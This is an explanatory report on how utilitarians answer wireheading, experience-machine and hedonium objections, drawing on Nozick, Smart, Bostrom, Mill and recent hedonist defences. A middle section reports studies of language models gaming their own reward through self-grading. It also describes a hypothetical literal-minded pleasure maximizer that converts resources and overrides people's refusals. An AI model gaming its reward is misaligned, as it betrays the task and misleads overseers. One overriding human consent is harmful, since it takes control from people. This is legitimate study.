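# Utilitarian replies to wireheading and pleasure-maximizer objections

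## The objection and the ways to answer it

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories according to which people should always promote overall welfare, meaning how well lives go for those who live them. The classical version, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, adds hedonism, the view that welfare consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain. In the resulting theory, hedonistic utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the greatest total of pleasure minus pain.

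A wire in the brain might supply more pleasure than friendship, work and art ever do, and a very simple artificial mind might feel bliss on a tiny fraction of what a human being needs to live. If so, hedonistic utilitarianism seems to favour a world of wired-up brains, or of countless tiny minds repeating one blissful moment. Most people find such worlds repellent and count that against the theory. This objection gained force when writers on artificial intelligence began to ask what a very capable machine would do if its makers gave it pleasure as its goal.

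### The parts of the theory

It matters which part of utilitarianism the objection hits. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, lists four claims that all utilitarians share:

- Consequentialism: one ought always to promote overall value.
- Welfarism: the value of an outcome depends wholly on the welfare of the individuals in it.
- Impartiality: a given quantity of welfare is equally valuable no matter who has it.
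- Aggregationism: the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of the lives it contains.

None of the claims so far refers to pleasure. Classical utilitarians add two more, hedonism and the total view. On the total view, one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total welfare, whether the extra welfare comes from making existing people better off or from creating new people with good lives.

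Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, divides utilitarianism in a similar way but into fewer parts. Classical hedonistic utilitarianism combines consequentialism, welfarism and hedonism, and other utilitarians keep the first two but change the account of welfare. Hedonism has two main rivals. Preference theory (Heathwood's "desire theory") holds that welfare consists in getting what one wants, or what one would want if better informed. Normally, the wanted thing must actually happen, and merely believing that it has is not enough. Objective-list theory holds that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not that person enjoys or wants them. A utilitarian can adopt any of the three theories and still add up welfare across everyone.

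### Three cases

Discussions of "wireheading" and "pleasure machines" tend to run together three thought experiments that differ a good deal.

The best known version of the objection comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, a passage of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagines that neuropsychologists can stimulate a person's brain so that the person seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while floating in a tank. Customers choose two years of experiences from a large library, come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years, and go back in. Inside, they do not know that they are in the tank. Nozick also rules out some practical reasons for refusing. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others, and he asks the reader to ignore the question of who services the machines.

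Nozick thinks we would not plug into the experience machine, and gives three reasons. First, we want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. Second, we want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is not brave, kind, witty or anything else, so Nozick calls plugging in "a kind of suicide". Third, the machine confines us to a man-made reality, where we have no contact with anything deeper than what people can construct.

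Nozick then imagines two more machines, meant to fix the first one's shortcomings. A "transformation machine" would first turn you into whatever sort of person you would like to be, and a "result machine" would produce in the world any result you would have produced. Nozick expects us to refuse these too, because they would be living our lives for us. In a test by Weijers, 84% of participants sided with Nozick on the original machine, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*.

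In a 1989 version, Nozick makes the choice one for the rest of a person's life. He also says more explicitly that contact with reality matters "whether or not we desire it", and that we desire it because it matters. This puts him closer to an objective-list theory than to preference theory. On preference theory, the machine may be the best thing for the minority who would happily plug in, but on a list that includes contact with reality, they lose something whatever they want. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the case threatens not only hedonism but any theory on which only mental states make a life go well.

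The philosopher J. J. C. Smart (1973), defending utilitarianism in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, discusses a cruder device, the electrode. He took it from experiments in which the psychologists Olds and Milner put electrodes into the brains of rats and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. Some rats neglected food and pressed every few seconds for hours. Smart imagines a human version, in which a bald-headed man has several electrodes in his skull, one for the pleasure of sex, one for eating and one for drinking.

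Smart's treatment is useful because it rules out the hedonist's usual reply. Bentham's followers can say that poetry is better than pushpin (a children's game) because it is more "fecund", meaning that it leads to further pleasures, for the reader and for others, and doesn't grow dull. But Smart imagines an electrode operator who does a full share of work at the office or factory, comes home to a few hours of stimulation, and suffers no bad after-effects. This pleasure is so great and so easily repeated that its lack of fecundity doesn't matter. Smart asks whether a society of such people would be what we have been striving for, and concludes that "the pure hedonist would have to say that it was", though he plainly dislikes the answer.

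Hedonium is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *Hedonium* credits the word to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the fullest description in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines an AI with hedonism as its final goal, which builds efficient computers and runs digital minds on them in states of euphoria. To save resources, the AI leaves out every faculty that pleasure does not require, which might include memory, sensory perception and language. It might also simulate the remaining circuitry coarsely, replace repeated computations with a lookup table, or have many minds share most of their machinery.

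A person in the experience machine keeps a rich and varied mental life but loses its connection with the world. The electrode operator keeps that connection (in Smart's version he goes to the office), but his pleasure is not pleasure *in* anything. Hedonium replaces people with minds that may have no beliefs at all. Such minds are not deceived about anything, so the objection to living in an illusion does not apply to them.

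Hedonium also tests more assumptions than the machine and the electrode, which test only hedonism because they concern which life is better for the person who lives it. Judging whether a world of hedonium is better than another world also involves adding up welfare and the total view. Someone could therefore think that a euphoric minimal mind has excellent welfare and still deny that a universe full of such minds would be better than ours.

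### Wireheading people and wireheading oneself

In this debate, philosophers use "wireheading" to mean producing pleasure or reward in people by acting directly on the brain's reward circuitry. In AI research, the word usually means an AI tampering with its own reward.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trace this use back to the same rats. They define wireheading as manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task that the reward was meant to encourage. If tampering always yields the maximum reward of 1, and honest work yields at most some r below 1, then tampering now is better by at least 1 − r, however much the agent discounts the future. To test whether real systems respond to this incentive, Africa and Ting trained small language models to write summaries and used each model's grade for its own work as its reward.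 Llama-3.1-8B's reward climbed to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. Under outside grading, the same model reached about 0.20. Capping the reward does not always prevent tampering. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes a standard learning algorithm that tampers with its own reward even though the total it can collect has a provable ceiling.

None of this bears directly on hedonistic utilitarianism, because a program that inflates its own score has failed at its task, and we need not suppose it enjoys anything. The worry about pleasure maximizers concerns an AI that succeeds at its task of producing pleasure in others. Tomasik (2014), in an essay on when agents fake their reward signals, explains why an AI could pursue such a task without wireheading itself. An agent whose goals concern the outside world will judge a proposed change to its own code by its present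 goals. Faking the signal would be very bad by those goals, because the agent would then stop improving the world. An AI of this kind may therefore be the best suited to filling the universe with hedonium and also the least likely to wirehead itself.

People understandably confuse reward with pleasure. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by reward, has the same logic as a "brute" hedonistic utilitarianism, because reward plays the role that pleasure plays for Bentham, and the agent maximizes it. But this analogy is about how agents choose, and it doesn't show that a reward signal feels good.

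### The Golem Genie

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) use a thought experiment to connect the philosophers' cases to the worry about AI. An unstoppably powerful genie announces that it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles. It will enforce them precisely, throughout the universe and forever. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory that anyone states to it. Muehlhauser and Helm call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly what it is told.

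If the genie is given hedonistic utilitarianism, they suggest, it will gather all available resources and tile the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each running an endless loop of the most pleasurable experience possible. Two properties of the genie explain this. *Superpower* is its unprecedented ability to reshape reality, which lets it use highly efficient methods that nobody expected. *Literalness* means that it recognizes only precisely specified rules and values, so it ignores anything people left unstated as common sense.

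The genie stands in for what this report calls a maximizer, an AI that pursues a stated objective as far as its abilities allow. A maximizer's behavior would depend on how its makers defined "pleasure" in its goal, and Muehlhauser and Helm consider two definitions. If pleasure is defined as a "gloss" that certain regions of the human brain add to sensations, the machine might apply the maximum gloss to everything people sense, or rebuild their brains so that lying motionless on the ground is ecstasy. Either result would be something like the electrode. If pleasure is defined as anything that functions as a reward signal, the machine could make something like hedonium, in the form of trillions of tiny minds that each run their signal up to the highest number they can.

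### Why a pleasure total leads to minimal minds

This outcome may look like a storyteller's exaggeration, but it follows from a short piece of arithmetic. Suppose there are various possible types of mind. A mind of type i costs cᵢ units of resources and yields hᵢ units of pleasure, net of pain, over its existence. Let nᵢ be the number of minds of that type, and R the total resources. The maximizer's problem is then:

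maximize Σ nᵢ·hᵢ subject to Σ nᵢ·cᵢ ≤ R

A unit of resources used on type i produces hᵢ/cᵢ units of pleasure, so moving resources from a type with a lower ratio to one with a higher ratio raises the total. The millionth copy of a mind adds as much pleasure as the first, so the total keeps rising until the lower type has no resources left. The total is therefore highest when all resources go to the type with the highest h/c (ignoring leftovers too small to make a whole mind), and it equals R times that ratio.

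Here is an example with R = 1,000. The numbers are invented, and only the pattern matters.

| Type of mind | Cost | Pleasure | Pleasure per unit of cost | Number affordable | Total pleasure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human life | 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| Minimal mind | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The minimal mind in this example is only half as well off as the human, but it comes out ahead because it needs far fewer resources. A human life would have to yield 500 units, fifty times what it does, to match what the same resources would yield in minimal minds. The humans' deaths count only as the loss of the pleasure they would have had.

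Smart anticipated this objection decades before anyone wrote about hedonium. He reasoned that if a contented sheep is as good as a contented philosopher, then perhaps we should use contraception to shrink the human population, keeping only enough people to look after large numbers of placid sheep. The same reasoning might extend to fish and beetles, if they can be contented too. Smart could set the question aside in practice because nobody who favoured such a replacement would have had any chance of getting it adopted. Superpower removes that reassurance. In terms of the formula, it makes R enormous and adds minimal minds to the types available. Literalness excludes any further term from the sum, such as a weight for people who already exist.

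In the example, putting such a term back to spare a single human displaces 100 minimal minds and lowers the total from 5,000 to 4,510. Across a whole universe, the proportional loss could be far smaller. In a passage quoted by Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, Bostrom imagines turning a hundred billion galaxies into hedonium and keeping the Milky Way for us. Bostrom leans towards this compromise and thinks it consistent with placing great weight on morality. Häggström is not convinced. The other galaxies are the same either way, so the choice concerns only the Milky Way, where it might mean 10²⁴ thriving beings instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. Even if that is a tiny fraction of the total, someone who judges outcomes by the total must count it as a greater loss than any in human history.

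The arithmetic depends on the total view. An average view ranks worlds by welfare per head, so it favors the ten humans over the thousand minimal minds, 10 to 5. The arithmetic also assumes that some minimal mind has the higher ratio. Nobody has measured h for an artificial mind, and genuine pleasure may require much of the resource-intensive machinery that Bostrom's AI removes.

### The argument, and where each reply enters

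The objection can now take a stricter form:

1. Hedonistic utilitarianism ranks this world (of hedonium, or of wired-up brains) best.
2. This world is not best.
3. So hedonistic utilitarianism is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of the theory has to reject one of them. Premise 1 is supported by the arithmetic and some guesses about the resources minds require, whereas the support for premise 2 is mostly that people recoil when they imagine the world in question.

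The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways of arguing from people's reactions to the experience machine. The first is a deductive argument that reality is valuable in itself because most reasonable people value it as well as pleasure. This is invalid, since what people value may not be what is valuable. The second, more careful argument is that reality's being valuable is the best explanation of why it matters to so many people. This argument can be challenged with a rival explanation. Muehlhauser and Helm draw a weaker conclusion from our dislike of pleasure-filled worlds, namely that pleasure is not the only thing we value. That is a claim about us, and it does not by itself establish premise 2.

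Utilitarians who accept the outcome deny premise 2. The LessWrong post *Hedonium is AI Alignment* argues that people would want a universe packed with bliss if they thought clearly, and that they resist the idea because they mistake familiar signs of a good life, such as variety, for the good itself. Other utilitarians grant that the revulsion is strong but offer a debunking argument, which aims to show that an intuition is poor evidence because of what causes it. They often suggest that the cause is status quo bias, an unjustified preference for leaving things as they are.

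Those who rank pleasures by quality deny premise 1. On Mill's view, now called qualitative hedonism, welfare is still pleasure, but a pleasure's worth depends on its kind as well as its amount. The figure of 5 for the minimal mind is wrong on this view because it measures only the amount. Premise 1 then holds only for Bentham's purely quantitative hedonism.

A utilitarian can also deny premise 1 and keep Bentham's hedonism unchanged. On this reply, the maximizer in the examples has produced a great deal of a measurable proxy for welfare, such as smiles, reports or brain signals, rather than welfare itself. A system's counter can be at its highest number without the system feeling bliss, and a rat can keep pressing a lever without enjoying it. If so, the world in the examples contains less pleasure than the objection assumes, and hedonistic utilitarianism doesn't rank it best.

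Utilitarians who replace pleasure with preferences or a list of goods can accept both premises and the conclusion. They reject the further conclusion that *utilitarianism* is false. They would deny premise 1 if it said "utilitarianism" instead of "hedonistic utilitarianism". On their accounts of welfare, a world without friendship, knowledge or satisfied preferences about anything real need not be the best one.

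Some of these replies are in tension. Utilitarians who debunk the revulsion have to treat it as weak evidence about value, but those who adopt Mill's hedonism or a list of goods usually do so because of such reactions, and so have to give them some weight.

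## Accepting the outcome: the case that pleasure is all that matters

The most direct reply to the objection is to deny premise 2 and hold that a world of wired-up brains, or of hedonium, would be the best one. Smart's own position is more guarded, even though he thought up the electrode operator while defending utilitarianism.

### What Smart concedes

Smart grants the hedonist that the electrode operator would be contented and would be enjoying himself. He hesitates only over the word "happy", and suggests this is because you can know you would be contented in some state and still be discontented now at the prospect of it. If someone told you that from tomorrow you must be an electrode operator, you might be annoyed today even though you knew you would then be perfectly satisfied. Smart also recalls a reverse case, in which he bought a cable-car ticket knowing that, halfway up the mountain,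 he would wish he hadn't.

On Smart's account of the word, when A calls B happy, A implies that B is fairly contented and often enjoys himself, but also expresses a favourable attitude to being in B's state. Two utilitarians could therefore agree on every fact about the operator and still disagree about whether he is happy. Smart thinks nothing further could settle the matter, because their disagreement is "simply an ultimate difference in attitude".

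Smart stops well short of accepting the outcome. He holds that basic ethical principles express attitudes, so on his view evidence could not refute premise 2. He admits that he wants to say men were made for higher things, even though he knows they evolved and weren't made for anything. He also explains our taste for complex and intellectual pleasures in evolutionary terms, since human beings owe their survival to their intelligence. A hedonist could use that explanation to discredit the taste, but Smart does not do so. When he states his own utilitarianism, he puts it in a hedonistic form for simplicity but declines to take sides.

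Smart tries to discredit our distaste for sadistic pleasure, which is a related case. He imagines a universe whose only sentient being falsely believes that others are in torment and is delighted by the thought. Smart judges this universe better than an empty one, since the sadist is happy and has nobody to harm. He compares our distaste to that of someone who got an electric shock every time they tasted cheese as a child and now finds cheese itself distasteful. Sadists in our world always do harm, he argues, so we mistake a dislike of sadism's effects for a dislike of sadism itself.

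One could say the same about the electrode. The people we know who spend their days on some effortless pleasure tend to neglect their work, their children and their health. Smart stipulated that the electrode has no such effects, but stipulating this doesn't change a reaction we learned from ordinary cases.

### Explaining the revulsion away

The general form of such a debunking argument is:

1. People recoil from the wired-up world because of some cause C.
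2. C would make them recoil whether or not anything besides pleasure matters.
3. So their recoil is weak evidence that something besides pleasure matters.

The second step carries the weight. Having a cause doesn't discredit a belief, since my belief that there is a table in front of me also has one. But the table is part of that cause, and without it I would probably not have the belief. In terms of probability:

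odds on hedonism after the recoil = odds before × P(recoil if hedonism is true) / P(recoil if hedonism is false)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people would recoil with probability 0.95 if hedonism were false. If hedonism were true, they might recoil with probability 0.2 if they judged without distortion, or 0.9 if a bias made them likely to recoil anyway.

| Confidence in hedonism beforehand | After the recoil, without distortion | After the recoil, with the bias |
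| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 17.4% | 48.6% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 9.5% |

Philosophers have proposed many candidates for C, and *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (Bramble 2016) collects the usual ones. People may forget that life in the experience machine would feel exactly like real life, or that the machine cannot break down. They may be answering a different question, such as whether it would be morally permissible to plug in. They may also be reacting out of disgust, fear of technology, or status quo bias (which experimenters have since tried to measure).

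Sharon Hewitt Rawlette thinks that much of the reluctance to enter the machine rests on good hedonistic reasons. She points out in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* (2023) that someone inside learns nothing about threats to their future welfare and could do nothing about them. They are at the mercy of the machine and of anyone who comes near it, and they can no longer help anybody else. A hedonist should be wary of all this too. Rawlette then asks what we would plan to do outside the machine if we could be sure that it was immensely intelligent and would look after us forever. Our help would not be needed there either, and the machine would at least give us the experience of doing something worthwhile.

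Evolution may also explain why people refuse the machine. Animals that cared about real food and real offspring would leave more descendants than animals satisfied with imitations, and they would refuse the machine even if pleasure were the only good. Another explanation is "hedonic conditioning", on which the refusal is itself a product of pleasure. Pursuing real friendships and achievements has usually brought us pleasure, so we come to want them for their own sake, and we go on wanting them in an imagined case where pursuing them would no longer bring us the most pleasure. Bramble mentions the philosopher Matthew Silverstein (2000) among those who trace the intuition to evolution or conditioning. The conditioning account might trouble someone who treats the refusal as a perception of value, but it doesn't weaken preference theory, on which a want counts towards welfare wherever it came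 from.

Bramble, himself a hedonist, finds these explanations insufficient. He says many of us can keep the details of the case in mind, set our fears aside and attend only to welfare, and plugging in still doesn't seem best. That is some evidence against the simpler explanations, such as that we forget the machine cannot break down, but it is weaker evidence against explanations that appeal to deep-seated biases, which can persist after we notice them. In *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, Neil Sinhababu expects hedonism to go on feeling wrong even to hedonists, just as an optical illusion looks the same after we learn the truth.

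Even a completely successful debunking argument only removes a reason against hedonism, without giving a reason for it. As the second row of the table shows, someone who gave hedonism a 10% chance before hearing of the machine should give it slightly less than 10% afterwards. The argument may also undermine the belief that pleasure is worth pursuing. Animals that did not find food and sex good would have left few descendants, so evolution would presumably have given us this belief whether or not it is true. Hedonists need some reason to think that it is better founded than the convictions they debunk.

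### Whether introspection shows that pleasure is good

Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* (2023), offers such a reason. His Reliability Argument has three premises:

- R1: A process is reliable to the degree that the beliefs it generates are likely to be true.
- R2: Phenomenal introspection reliably generates the belief that pleasure is good.
- R3: No other process is independently reliable in generating moral beliefs.

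He concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing.

R1 is a definition. If a process generates 1,000 beliefs of which 954 are true, and you know nothing else about one of them, you should give it a probability of 95.4%. To apply this to ethics without already assuming which moral beliefs are true, you can check indirectly how reliable a process is by looking at how well it does on nonmoral matters, whether it leads different people to contradict one another, and whether its history would make its reliability a coincidence.

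"Phenomenal introspection" in R2 means attending to what an experience is like. You can learn this way that an experience of sound has a certain volume, or that an experience of lemon yellow is bright. Sinhababu thinks that attending to pleasure reveals its goodness in the same way. He compares this to Galileo turning his telescope on Jupiter after it had proved reliable for viewing distant things on Earth. Since you expect other people's experiences of sound to have volume, you should also expect their pleasure to be good. You should expect the same of a minimal mind's pleasure, if it felt any.

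The case for R3 rests mainly on moral disagreement. Societies have disagreed about slavery, sexual morality, the treatment of animals and even genocide. In the longer paper, Sinhababu cites the end of the *Odyssey*, where Telemachus hangs twelve servant women and Homer treats it as a minor event in a happy ending. When people contradict each other about an objective matter, at least one of them is wrong. Widespread disagreement therefore means widespread error, and whatever process produces most of our moral beliefs must have produced much of that error. Evolution gives a second reason for doubt, because it selects for moral beliefs that help us reproduce, whether or not they are true. Sinhababu argues that natural selection did make introspection accurate, because creatures that couldn't tell what they were experiencing would have fared badly, and that the belief that pleasure is good is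 a by-product of this accuracy.

The premises support a weaker conclusion than the one drawn. If every other source of moral belief is unreliable, we lack evidence that friendship and knowledge are good, but we haven't gained evidence that they aren't. The longer paper concludes only that we should doubt that anything else is good, not that we should deny it. An AI deciding whether to dismantle everything except pleasure would need to know whether doubt or denial is correct. The 2023 essay tries to justify denial by appealing to simplicity. Chemists identified water with H₂O without testing all the water in the world, and Sinhababu thinks that ethicists might similarly identify goodness with pleasure. But chemists could take samples from anywhere, while introspection can examine only experiences, so it would find goodness only there even if goodness also existed elsewhere.

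R2 also has problems. In *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is willing to grant that we have unusually direct access to what pleasure is like, but he denies that this gives us access to its value. The claim that pleasure *is* good, in the sense that we ought to promote it, goes beyond the description that it *feels* good. A nihilist, who thinks that nothing matters, can agree that pleasure feels good, and even that nobody could be wrong about how it feels, and still see no reason to promote it.

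Carlsmith argues that introspection can't show that pleasure is good, on either of two views of what value is. If value is something over and above the natural world, we would have exactly the same introspective evidence even if value attached to eating bricks instead of to pleasure. If value is itself a natural property, such as pleasantness, we need an argument about which natural property the word "good" refers to, and introspection won't provide one.

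Sinhababu holds the second view and gives an argument of the required kind, which he calls the Universality Argument. He proposes that to call something good is to say that it should please every possible being with moral feelings. A feeling is as it should be when it is accurate, and it is accurate when it is the same as what it represents, just as a quotation repeats the original words and empathy for a sad friend is itself sad. Only pleasure is the same as everybody's pleasure, so pleasure is what should please everybody.

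The step from accuracy to sameness is hard to accept, because the word "red" isn't red and a fuel gauge can be accurate without containing any fuel. Sinhababu chooses sameness mainly because it sets one standard for all possible beings. That explains why someone who believes in universal morality would want the step to be right. Without this step, R2 rests on an analogy between goodness and loudness.

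R3 is also a problem for R2, because people disagree about pleasure too. Someone who feels guilty about sex may think that the pleasure of it is bad. Sinhababu replies that this verdict comes from guilt or disgust, which can overpower introspection, so the disagreement discredits only those emotions. The reply is consistent, since one small process can be reliable while most moral thinking goes wrong. But it needs independent evidence about which process produced which verdict. Otherwise anybody could defend a favourite source of moral belief by blaming every contrary verdict on some other source. Philosophers who deny that a torturer's pleasure has any value are a harder case. They needn't be disgusted by pleasure, or think that the torturer's feels different from anyone else's. If they agree with hedonists about the feeling but disagree about its worth, the verdict on its worth seems to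 come from somewhere other than introspection.

Even if introspection shows that pleasure is good, it is unclear how much that establishes. "Pleasure is good" might mean only that, other things being equal, there is nothing wrong with pleasure and we often come to want it, which hardly anyone disputes. A pleasure maximizer needs the much more specific claim that every pleasure is worth having, that more is always better, and that no state without pleasure is worth wanting for itself. It is hard to see how savouring a drink could establish this, since it concerns how to treat pleasure in every situation. It is even harder to see how it could show that the millionth copy of a blissful mind adds as much value as the first, as the arithmetic behind hedonium requires.

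### Whether pleasure is good by definition

Rawlette tries to base the link between pleasure and value on the meaning of words. According to her "analytic hedonism", being intrinsically good just *is* having the felt quality that pleasures share. She argues that beings who had never felt pleasure or pain might still seek some things and avoid others, but wouldn't understand what it means for something to be worth seeking. She imagines a scientist listing the qualities of human experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, the scientist comes to two qualities that can only be described as "good" and "bad", so describing them accurately already means evaluating them.

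The classic objection is G. E. Moore's open question argument. Whatever descriptive property someone offers as the definition of "good", we can still sensibly ask whether things with that property are good. "Is pleasure good?" seems open in a way that "Is pleasure pleasant?" does not. Rawlette answers that it seems open only because "good" has several senses. Some pleasures lead to harm or reveal a nasty character, and so are not good all things considered. But if someone insisted that pleasant feelings were *intrinsically* bad in every way, we would wonder whether they meant the same feelings as we do. She accepts that a torturer's pleasure is intrinsically as good as an equally intense pleasure in nursing an injured bird, although the torturer's disposition is terrible.

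This test of coherence suggests that we cannot coherently deny that pleasure is good in some way. But Rawlette also needs to show that nothing else is intrinsically good, and the test counts against that claim. "Knowledge is intrinsically good, even when nobody enjoys it" may be false, but we can easily understand it. If Rawlette's definition were right, the sentence would be as incoherent as one about married bachelors. Carlsmith adds that Rawlette's argument depends entirely on this definition, and that being acquainted with pleasure gives us no particular reason to accept it.

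Rawlette's argument is stronger when she claims that the badness of pain is something we feel. Some patients on morphine still notice the sensation of pain but no longer mind it, so minding it must be a separate part of the experience. The surgeon Paul Brand made gloves and socks with pressure sensors for leprosy patients, who cannot feel damage to their hands and feet. The patients ignored the warning signals because the signals didn't hurt. These cases are good evidence that suffering has a felt quality that motivates us to act, but they don't settle whether that quality is what the word "bad" means.

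### Whether something we never feel can benefit us

Bramble starts from what he calls the experience requirement, which says that something can benefit or harm you only if it affects what your experiences are like. He argues that if fame or success could benefit you without affecting your experiences, it could do so after your death, but that nothing can benefit the dead. Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson became very famous after they died, and this did not make their lives any less unfortunate. The requirement explains why, since the dead have no experiences.

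Getting from there to hedonism takes two more steps. The first is that if benefits must affect our experiences, this is probably because benefiting someone consists in affecting their experiences. The second is that, if so, it probably consists in affecting their pleasures and pains. Bramble acknowledges that he assumes the second step without argument. This is a large assumption, since someone might think that wonder or a sense of understanding enriches a life beyond the pleasure it gives. He also admits that posthumous benefits might be real but slight, though he can think of no principled reason why they would be slight.

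Bramble imagines a machine that works out every experience you would have had outside it and gives you exactly those. He thinks entering it would make no difference to your welfare, though he grants that not everyone will agree. This is a cleaner test than Nozick's of whether reality itself matters, because no pleasures are lost or gained.

Bramble's defence is in tension with Sinhababu's. Bramble holds that what makes an experience a pleasure is how it feels, and critics object that sunbathing and drinking a cold beer have no feeling in common. He replies that we are poor judges of our own experience. You may not realise that a refrigerator's whine was making you miserable until it stops. So pleasures might share a feeling that we fail to notice. Sinhababu, however, needs introspection to be reliable enough to support the whole of ethics. He can point out that even Eric Schwitzgebel, a leading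 sceptic about introspection, allows that we can tell when we are in serious pain. A hedonist who wants both defences has to maintain that introspection reliably shows that pleasures are valuable, even though it is bad at detecting what they have in common.

Bramble doesn't accept the outcome. He suspects that Nozick's machine could not supply the full pleasures of love, because nobody in it loves you. (If it could, he thinks it would be best to plug in.) He also holds that a purely repeated pleasure adds nothing in itself to the welfare of a life. A mind that repeats one blissful moment for a million years would then be no better off than it was after the first. A maximizer could avoid this by making a new mind for each moment, and Bramble's theory is about single lives, so it doesn't settle how to count the copies. But he writes in a footnote that he is tempted to see only one individual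 when two lives are identical in every experience. If he is right, countless identical minds might count as one. Bramble can therefore deny premise 1 while remaining a hedonist.

### Impartial benevolence

In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) use evolution to support utilitarianism as well as to attack its rivals. We would expect evolution to make people care about themselves, their relatives and those who can return a favour, but not to make them believe that the good of distant strangers matters just as much, because acting on that belief usually lowers one's chances of reproducing. They infer that we are more likely to have grasped this principle, universal benevolence, by reason. They call the argument persuasive but not decisive.

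If the evolutionary argument works, it supports impartiality, but as Singer and de Lazari-Radek acknowledge, impartiality does not specify what is valuable in itself. If only autonomous action had value, impartiality would require us to care only about beings that can act autonomously. To defend hedonism, Singer and de Lazari-Radek turn to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought that on reflection we will agree that only conscious experience is ultimately desirable, with pleasure counting for and pain against. This appeals to considered judgement, but many people reach a different judgement after reflecting on the experience machine. A hedonist who dismisses their judgement as a product of evolution needs to explain why Sidgwick's is not.

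Singer and de Lazari-Radek accept some unwelcome conclusions. They hold that if you choose the flavour of sorbet you like less, and nobody else gains, you have done something slightly wrong. But they acknowledge that much remains unsettled. If pleasure is a particular feeling, as sweetness is a particular taste, they would need to explain why only that feeling has value, even for people who don't want it. If pleasure is whatever feeling we want for its own sake, its value seems to come from our wanting it. They are also unsure how to answer an argument from neuroscience that pleasure and pain are not two ends of one scale. That argument would need an answer if a maximizer had to subtract one from the other.

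### From the machine to hedonium

Most of the debunking explanations concern a choice about one's own future. Someone considering a distant galaxy of hedonium isn't worried about waking up in a faulty tank, giving up a familiar life or missing friends. Conditioning explains our attachment to our own pursuits better than it explains a judgement about other minds' bliss. So if people still recoil at turning a lifeless galaxy into hedonium, hedonists need a different explanation.

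Our aversion to hedonium may come partly from prejudice. Rawlette, following Singer, notes how consistently people have undervalued those unlike themselves in race, sex or religion, and she accepts that a very happy pig may have a more valuable life than a barely happy human being. A minimal mind would be far less like us than a pig is. The aversion may also come from a failure of imagination. We can picture life in the experience machine, since it would feel like ordinary life at its best, but we have no idea what it would be like to be hedonium. Carlsmith, who is not a hedonist, warns against sneering at it. If you could experience it, he writes, it would seem "something roaring with life and laughter and victory and love". His description helps correct the picture of a twitching rat, but we know laughter, victory and love from human lives, and a mind without memory or perception might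 have nothing like them.

Debunking works better when the hedonium would replace us, because evolution would certainly have made us hate the idea of dying, with all our relatives, to make room for something else. But replacement also raises an objection that doesn't depend on whose life goes better. In a story by Carlsmith, a physicist called Phoebe has publicly and repeatedly refused to enter an experience machine. Her neighbour Allan, a convinced hedonist, drugs her, puts her in one, and leaves her family with an android that they cannot tell from her. Another neighbour, Wendell, sees this and wants to take an axe to the machine. Wendell isn't choosing anything for himself, so explanations that appeal to fear or habit about one's own life don't fit him well. He objects because Allan overrode Phoebe's refusal, and he can do so without thinking that she is worse off.

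Hedonists can answer that a rule against kidnapping produces more pleasure in the long run. Rawlette argues that utilitarians should generally respect rights because people predict consequences badly, need to coordinate, and favour themselves and those they love. But these are human limitations, and a far more capable maximizer might have few of them. Rawlette would also let us override a right when it is overwhelmingly clear that doing so would have much better consequences. If the arithmetic behind hedonium is correct, a maximizer could conclude that every person who refused was such a case.

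## Ranking pleasures by quality: Mill and later revisions of hedonism

Hedonists who find that conclusion intolerable can question the assumption behind it that only the amount of each pleasure matters. In Mill's qualitative hedonism, the kind of pleasure matters too.

### A doctrine worthy of swine

Ancient critics thought hedonism was beneath human dignity and compared the followers of Epicurus to pigs. John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), reports that many people still thought the theory "worthy only of swine". Mill repeats the Epicureans' answer that the critics are the ones insulting humanity, because they assume that people can enjoy nothing that pigs cannot. If that were so, a pig's life would be good enough for us, and saying so would be no insult. But people also take pleasure in thought, feeling and imagination, and once they are aware of these faculties, they don't count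 anything that leaves them out as happiness.

Bentham could agree with most of this. Earlier utilitarians had argued that mental pleasures last longer, cost less and are safer than bodily ones, and Mill thinks they proved it. But these advantages depend on circumstances. Bentham, in a passage quoted by Sumner (1996) in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics*, says that pleasure is the only good and that this is equally true of every sort of pleasure. Smart's electrode is safe and never grows dull, so it has the same advantages. Mill claims that poetry is a better pleasure in itself. Saunders (2010), in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, gives a case where the two positions differ. On the night before your execution, it no longer matters which pleasure will last or lead to others. If poetry and pushpin would give you the same amount of pleasure that night, only Mill has a reason to recommend poetry.

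Mill ranks pleasures by the preferences of competent judges, people who know both pleasures and are equally able to enjoy both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, that one is more desirable. If they would keep it even though it brought more discontent, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other "which their nature is capable of", its quality is so superior that quantity hardly matters. Where the judges disagree, the majority decides.

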